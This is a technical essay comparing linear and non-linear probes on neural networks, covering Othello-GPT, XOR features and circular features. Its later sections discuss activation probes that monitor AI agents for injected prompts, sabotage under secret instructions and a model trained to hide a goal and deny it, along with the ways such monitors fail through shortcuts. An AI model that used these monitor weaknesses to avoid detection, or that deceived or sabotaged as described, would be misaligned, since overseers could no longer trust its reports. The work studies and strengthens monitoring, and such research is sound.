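The quadratic probe's two largest eigenvalues, −8.47 and −2.58, have the same sign, which also favours an ellipse. If the principal components kept their original scale, the ellipse in the plane of the two eigenvectors is about 1.8 times as long as it is wide (√(8.47/2.58)). Nobody has compared this plane with Perduta's, so the two may not contain the same ellipse.

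The third entrant also has evidence for a single dimension. The entrant used distributed alignment search, which trains an alignment map like those studied by Sutter and colleagues, to find one non-linear coordinate, and flipped the network's output by changing it. This is compatible with the bullseye, because distance from the centre is a single non-linear coordinate.

A researcher who tried only a one-dimensional probe could easily have settled for its accuracy of 0.947. That probe would have made about twice as many errors as the two-dimensional one (5.3% against 2.7%), probably because two noisy measurements of distance are better than one. The researcher would also have missed the role of sentiment. More seriously, they would have wrongly concluded that moving a text at right angles to the probe's axis never changes the network's answer, when Perduta's map shows that it can.

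### How many hidden units the feature needs

Neither Perduta nor *One axis and two features* reports AUC by hidden width and seed, so we can't calculate a success rate for each width from their results. We can still work out the minimum width from the geometry. Two ReLU units facing opposite ways along the food axis are enough to separate the texts, as in the three-cluster example. A probe needs at least three units to reproduce the network's own boundary, because two can mark off a strip or a wedge but cannot enclose a region.

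Three units enclose the centre only if they face outwards on all sides. Suppose that n units face random directions in the plane and keep them during training. They leave a gap if all n directions fit within a half-circle. Any one of the n could be the first going clockwise, and each of the other n − 1 then falls in the half-circle after it with probability ½, so

chance of enclosing the centre = 1 − n × (½)^(n−1).

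The chance is 25% for three units, 81% for six and 96.5% for nine. Results from real training will differ from these figures, as they do from the idealised model for the three clusters. A probe meant to reproduce the network's boundary may therefore need to be wider than one meant only to reach a high AUC.

The network's next layer works in much the same way. Perduta found that each of the layer's 16 most important units for country becomes more active beyond a line across the plane, and that the units face outwards in different directions. The sum of their activations approximates the distance from the centre, which the following layer can read linearly. The lines are unevenly spaced, which makes the boundary more like an ellipse than a circle.

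### Networks that entrants trained themselves

In the final task, entrants produced several networks whose hidden structure they had chosen in advance. For one network, a probe had an almost perfect AUC even though it fit a structure that the network did not use.

The entrant reserved three of the 64 numbers at layer L for country and trained them to place country texts on an inner sphere and all other texts on an outer one. A second version used a tube around a helix, with country texts closer to the core. The probe was a fixed formula that compared a text's distance from the centre or core with the two target distances. To test whether the network used the three numbers, the entrant switched them from typical non-country values to typical country values and measured how much the network's country score changed before it was converted to a probability.

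| Network | AUC of the distance probe | AUC of a linear probe on all 64 numbers | Change in the network's country score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres, shape only | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.02 |
| Spheres, trained to use the shape | 0.9997 | 0.574 | 3.08 |
| Helix, shape only | 0.9996 | 0.9997 | 0.04 |
| Helix, trained to use the shape | 0.994 | 0.671 | 1.90 |

In the first network, the switch raised the odds the network gave to "country" by about 2%. In the second, it multiplied them by about 22. The distance probe was small and easy to interpret, but its AUC was practically the same in both networks, so only the intervention revealed this difference. The first network was reading country from the other 61 numbers, where a linear probe had an AUC of 0.9998, rather than from the spheres.

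*One axis and two features* describes two more networks, trained with an *adversary*, a linear classifier that learns to predict country from the layer while the rest of the network learns to make it fail. Their AUCs were similar to those of BlueDot's network, but the arrangements were different.

| Network | Where the country texts are | Linear AUC | MLP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's | Between the other texts on the food axis | 0.487 | 0.987 |
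| Adversary only | In two clumps, with the other texts between them | 0.519 | 0.974 |
| Adversary and a target shape of two discs | In a single cloud | 0.650 | 0.974 |

The first two networks arrange the texts in nearly opposite ways, with country texts in the middle in one and on the outside in the other. The gap between a linear and an MLP probe shows that a weighted sum is not enough to detect the feature, but finding out how the network represents it still requires reading or plotting the probe.

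A quadratic probe was enough to read country from Perduta's own network, even though the way the network stores country seems to require a more complicated probe. The quadratic probe's accuracy was about 0.99, compared with 0.636 for a linear probe. The network stores country in one of eight "locker" neurons, and three other features (question, number and colour) determine which one. A paired locker stores the opposite value, and the remaining six stay neutral.

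Degree two is enough because the probe doesn't need the full three-part address. The neutral lockers contribute nothing, so the difference between the two lockers in each pair shows which pair is in use. Two addresses that share a pair must differ in at least one of the three features, so multiplying the pair's difference by that feature determines which locker holds the true value. Four products, one for each pair, can decode the whole scheme.

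The interventions gave less clear results than the decoding. Rewriting the correct pair flipped 94.5% of the network's country predictions, but rewriting a random wrong pair still flipped 28.7%, so the network did not follow the locker scheme as strictly as it was designed to.

Deliberately hiding a feature from linear probes was difficult. The third entrant trained a network to store sentiment as a ring, with positive texts on a circle and negative texts at its centre. When the ring occupied two of the 64 dimensions at layer L, its radius gave sentiment with a score of 0.98, but a linear probe on the whole layer still reached 0.93. Training the network harder to remove this linear copy of sentiment damaged the rest of the layer. Perduta expects that BlueDot also trained its network to make country hard to read linearly at layer L.

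## Linear and non-linear probes compared on language models

BlueDot built its network to contain a feature that linear probes can't read. In an ordinary language model, researchers have to infer how features are stored, often by comparing the performance of different probes. These comparisons can be misleading. In Othello-GPT, a large gap between linear and MLP probes suggested that the model stores its board non-linearly, but changing the labels removed the gap.

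### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal next moves, using 20 million random legal games recorded only as lists of moves, such as A4 or H6. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Leaving out one of the four possible opening moves during training raised the error rate only to 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

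Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe (%) | MLP probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

On the untrained network, the MLP probe was hardly better than the linear one, so it could not recover the board from just any network's activations. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model has a non-linear representation of the board. They also changed activations until the MLP probe classified one square as a different colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

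The linear probe did even worse than its error rate of 20.4% suggests, because it recovered almost no information about the colour of occupied squares. Always predicting "empty" gives an error of 47%, so 47% of the squares are occupied. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed its colour at random would be wrong on half of these, or 23.5% of all squares, which is only slightly worse than the linear probe.

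Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer with these labels, compared with at most 75.0% when the labels were black and white. An MLP probe reached at most 98.7% on the black and white labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same linear probe results for the new labels, from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last. It also reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version of the model.

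The 75.0% baseline accuracy for colours is an error rate of 25%, compared with 20.4% in the original study, but this difference is small next to the gain from relabelling. Nanda and colleagues' baseline for an untrained network is less useful because its accuracy was at most 37%, while always answering "empty" should give about 53%.

The new labels work because colour depends on two facts at once:

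| Player to move | Disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

This is an XOR, like the calculator's "odd sum", so an MLP probe can combine the two facts but a linear probe can't. The network had therefore done the hard part, keeping track of the flips, and the MLP probe computed the final XOR.

A gap between a linear and an MLP probe can therefore come from the choice of labels, even when the network stores its own variables linearly. The untrained network was a good control for a probe that computes the labels entirely by itself, but not for one that computes only the last step.

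Interventions did not reveal the mistake either, because edits based on either probe could control the model, even though only the linear probe described the model's variables simply. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's colour by adding the linear probe's direction to the activations, then counted the legal moves the model missed plus the illegal ones it predicted. These edits averaged 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for edits based on the MLP probe and 2.72 for no edit.

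A researcher can check for this situation with little compute. If the network probably tracks some yes/no variable, such as whose turn it is, the researcher can train one linear probe on the examples where the answer is yes and another on those where it is no. In Othello-GPT, each probe would identify the colours, but their directions for telling black from white would be opposite.

The relabelled probe doesn't explain all of the model's behaviour. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the full set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

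### Do language models represent every XOR?

Colour in Othello-GPT is an XOR that a linear probe can't read. In 2024, researchers debated whether large language models linearly represent the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features, including pairs that the model has no reason to combine. For example, the XOR of "the statement is true" and "the text mentions a banana" holds when exactly one of the two does. Sam Marks started the debate with a forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* Marks had expected the answer to be no, but linear probes could read the XOR in every case the post tested.

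Such XORs could appear by accident. In the calculator, one extra ReLU unit was enough to make "odd sum" linearly readable. A language model's layers contain thousands of non-linear units that each respond to a mixture of features, so together they may make many XORs linearly readable even if the model uses none of them.

People often prefer linear probes because a linear probe can't compute an XOR itself, so its success seems to show that the network computed it for a purpose. If networks produce XORs of everything as a by-product, a linear probe's success is much weaker evidence that the network uses the probed property.

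The other problem is generalisation. Suppose that a is the property of interest, b is irrelevant, and b is false in all the training examples. Then "a XOR b" is the same as a throughout training, so the trained probe uses both. When b is true, "a XOR b" is the opposite of a.

For example, one number in the activation might be +1 when a is true and −1 when a is false, while another is +s when the XOR is true and −s when it is false. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights will weight the two numbers in the ratio 1 to s. When a is true, the probe's scores are as follows.

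| Strength of the XOR (s) | Score when b is false, as in training | Score when b is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | −1.25 |

At s = 1, the probe has an AUC of 0.5 once b changes, and at s = 1.5 it ranks every pair the wrong way round. But linear probes often generalise to new kinds of text, which is why Marks found the result puzzling. One explanation is that the XORs are present but weak, since at s = 0.3 the probe's AUC falls only slightly. A probe trained on the XOR itself can still read a weak signal by giving it a large weight, so high accuracy on the XOR doesn't show that s is large.

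Othello-GPT is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that a model represents every XOR linearly. If Othello-GPT did this, a linear probe could read colours as accurately as "mine" and "yours", but it reads them less accurately. This argument assumes that a linear probe can also read whose turn it is. The published tables don't include this result, but it is likely, since some of the model's attention heads attend only to one player's moves. The model is also small, and larger models may represent more XORs linearly by accident.

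When researchers can name b, they can balance it in the training data. The XOR then no longer predicts a, so training doesn't favor a probe that relies on it. Researchers can't balance irrelevant features that nobody has thought of.

### Features that need more than one dimension

A linear probe can also succeed and still give an incomplete description. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need several dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into smaller features that either vary independently or never occur together. They searched for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The features they found include the days of the week and the months of the year, each arranged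 in a circle.

A circle suits a calculation such as "two days after Saturday" because moving around it returns to the start. Engels and colleagues found that models use circular representations of days and months in such calculations, and supported this with interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Interventions give stronger evidence than a plot or a probe. Days and months are unusual, however, in being periodic.

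Linear probes would not have revealed the circle. When seven points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so seven linear probes could name the day perfectly. A line can also separate "Saturday or Sunday" from the other days, but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". Of the 128 ways to label seven days yes or no, a line can separate 44, which matches Cover's formula.

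Two linear scores are enough to plot the circle, because its two coordinates are weighted sums of the activation. This would be true even if a linear probe failed on "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". A feature can therefore need more than one direction without needing a non-linear probe.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a small transformer trained to multiply. Linear directions can identify each digit, but the digits' representations also form a pentagonal prism that separates odd from even digits and groups them by their remainder after division by five. Someone who only trained a linear probe for each digit would miss this pattern.

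The paper's main experiment looks for shared structure among the linear directions in Othello-GPT. The tensor-product probe described earlier matches the accuracy of ordinary linear probes with fewer parameters. It learns 52 numbers for each square and two for each state (empty, mine or yours). A linear map turns the activation into a 52×2 table B, and the score for square s in state c is

rₛᵀ B f_c,

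where rₛ holds the numbers for the square and f_c those for the state. Most of the probe's 56,582 parameters are in the map, which has 52 × 2 × 512 = 53,248 weights.

The tensor-product probe needs fewer parameters partly because it uses the structure of squares and states, not only because the linear directions are redundant. A standard low-rank compression of the linear probe to about the same number of parameters had an accuracy of 85%, and it needed about 1.5 times as many parameters as the tensor-product probe to reach 99%.

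The numbers the probe learns for each square also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in the probe are also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their numbers are. A control experiment replaced the model's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and its state, to test whether the probe creates this pattern itself. The probe was still 99% accurate, but distance on the board explained only 24% of the variation.

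So accuracy was the same whether or not the activations contained the extra structure, and some of the pattern came from the probe and the games. The paper doesn't claim that Othello-GPT itself builds its board this way.

### Comparisons on classification and monitoring tasks

Most people who train probes on large language models want to classify text or detect bad behaviour. For many ordinary properties, linear probes are hard to beat. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared five methods on 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. Each method used the last token's activation at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and at most 1,024 training examples. Logistic regression, which is a linear probe, had the highest test AUC more often than any other method, including MLP probes.

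The MLP probes had one to three hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten randomly chosen combinations of settings out of a possible 225, so better ones may exist. They also describe the collection as linear probing datasets, so it may leave out properties that need a non-linear probe. The result supports trying logistic regression first when examples are scarce, but it doesn't show that a larger probe never helps.

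Linear probes also did well on a harder monitoring task. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained them on eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether the latest tool result shown to an AI agent contained an injected attack. None of the tasks, attacks or agent instructions in the main test appeared in the training set. The best layer's AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59.

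These figures are slightly too high, because Dong and colleagues chose each model's best layer by its score on the same test. But the signal was easy to learn. For Qwen3-8B, 256 training examples gave an AUC of 0.909, and results were stable across 256 seeds at each training size. Dong and colleagues also report consistently strong results with other probe architectures. A non-linear probe has little room to improve on a linear one that already reaches 0.979.

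Larger probes had a clearer advantage in a study of deception. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four types of probe on about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant said something it had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent may also have secret instructions to do something else. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". A good probe gives steps higher scores after the agent begins its secret task.

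The table shows results for Kimi K3, the model with the largest differences. The linear and MLP probes each average the outputs of six separate probes, one per layer.

| Probe | Activations used | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token, six layers separately | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP, 256 units | One token, six layers separately | 11,013,126 | 0.94 |
| Covariance | Many tokens, six layers together | 5,538,177 | 0.98 |
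| Axial | Many tokens, six layers together | 8,134,401 | 0.98 |

The covariance probe reduces each token's activations to 64 weighted sums, then uses their averages and how they vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers.

On the larger models other than Kimi K3, all four probes were within 0.05 of each other. The ranking also depends on the measure. When Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of innocent steps, the covariance probe caught the most bad steps on five of the nine models, the axial probe on two, and the MLP and linear probes on one each. They trained every probe with a single seed, so small differences may not be repeatable.

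Both studies tested Kimi K3. A linear probe on one layer detected injected attacks with an AUC of 0.977, but the average of six linear probes detected sabotage with an AUC of only 0.89. The tests differ in more than the property being detected, since the sabotage probes were trained on lies and had to generalise to agents' actions. Still, the comparison suggests that the right probe depends on the task as much as on the model.

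### More capacity or more input

The larger probes in *Telling FIBS* can compute more complicated functions than the linear probe, and they can also use more tokens and combine layers. On Kimi K3, the MLP probe had twice as many parameters as the covariance probe but a lower AUC, so parameter count alone does not explain the differences in AUC.

The linear and MLP probes receive the same activations, so comparing them isolates the effect of capacity. The next table uses conversations held out from the training data. For these two probes, it gives the AUC averaged over the six separate layers.

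| Probe | Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| MLP, 256 units | 0.956 | 0.982 | 0.917 |
| Covariance | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Axial | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Moving from a linear to an MLP probe raised the AUC by 0.031 on Qwen and 0.013 on Nemotron. On Kimi K3 the AUC fell slightly, because Hollinsworth and colleagues had tuned the training settings on Qwen. With the best settings for Kimi K3, the MLP probe reached an AUC of 0.946, 0.023 above the linear probe. Moving from the MLP to the covariance probe added more on every model, even with those better settings.

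Access to more tokens and layers therefore seems to matter more than capacity, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the covariance probe also multiplies features together, which adds capacity. The experiment lacks a linear probe that reads all the tokens and layers for comparison. The part of the covariance probe that uses only averages could serve as one.

The linear probe may also have been undertrained. Its loss was lowest at the highest learning rate tested, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say a wider search would probably have lowered the loss for both the linear and MLP probes. The linear baseline in the Gemini study had the same problem. A linear probe trained to its optimum might narrow the gap.

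A probe can use every token in a text with only about twice as many weights as a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one with two weight vectors. The first determines how much attention each token gets, and the second gives each token a score. The probe adds up the scores, weighted by attention, so it can find a property anywhere in the text.

One study investigated earlier claims that probes on sparse autoencoder features beat ordinary probes. When both kinds used only the last token, the autoencoder probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. When only the autoencoder probes could use all the tokens, they did better on 19.6%. Letting the ordinary probes use all the tokens too reduced this to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from the extra tokens.

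### Does a monitor need a transparent probe?

The main argument against powerful probes, that the probe may compute the answer instead of the network, does not apply to monitoring. A probe that does the last step itself would mislead someone who wants to know how Othello-GPT stores its board, but it would help someone who wants to catch a dangerous action.

The gain in detection from a non-linear probe can be large. For Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena, the linear probe ranks 11% of pairs wrongly and the covariance probe 2%. On Qwen3.5-397B, with false alarms limited to 1%, the covariance probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more bad steps than a language model that read the agent's actions. The probe also costs much less to run than the language model. There would need to be a good reason to give up these gains for a formula that a person can read.

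One reason is that a test may share a flaw with the training data. The prompt-injection probe that Li, Fan and Zhuang studied, for example, had mostly learned to detect banners with text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where a single autoencoder feature reached an AUC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A detector based on this difference could pass every test on the same dataset and fail elsewhere.

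More varied data can reduce the risk of shortcuts. Dong and colleagues cite the banner study and treat the gap between the training AUC and the AUC on unfamiliar attacks as a sign of shortcuts. The gap was large with few training examples and narrowed as they added more. But this method can only detect shortcuts that fail on the unfamiliar attacks, so it would miss a clue present in every simulated attack.

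People can learn what a probe responds to without reading its weights. After finding the punctuation problem, Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it was most active on punctuation. This method requires only the probe's scores, so it would work equally well for an MLP probe or a small transformer. Replacing the words on a banner with meaningless characters also works for any probe.

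A probe's simple formula may not show what the probe tracks. Dong and colleagues compared the scores of their linear probes with each model's tendency to agree with statements about its situation. The scores best matched "prompt-injection risk is present" for some models and more specific statements for others, such as that a tool result seemed to contain malicious instructions. All of these probes are weighted sums trained in the same way, yet they appear to track different things. The truncated polynomial classifiers described earlier have a similar limitation, since their exact explanation is spread over millions of pairs.

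Readable inputs can still help explain a failure. One autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. Because the probe used a single feature, they could test that feature on translations of the phrase, and they found that it did not respond to the French one. If the probe had combined thousands of numbers, the AUC would have shown that it failed but not why.

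Knowing what a probe responds to matters most when nobody can check its answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. Their axial probe caught 94% of the false denials to these customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate. It caught only 2% of the denials to free-tier users, to whom the model does not promote the provider.

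Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, when talking to free users, may not "believe" that it has the hidden goal, in which case the probe correctly raised no alarm. Alternatively, the probe may have missed the lies. Its AUC for free users was still 75%, so its scores differed somewhat between denials of the real goal and denials of goals the model did not have. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about what the score measures, which a higher AUC on the business customers would not provide.
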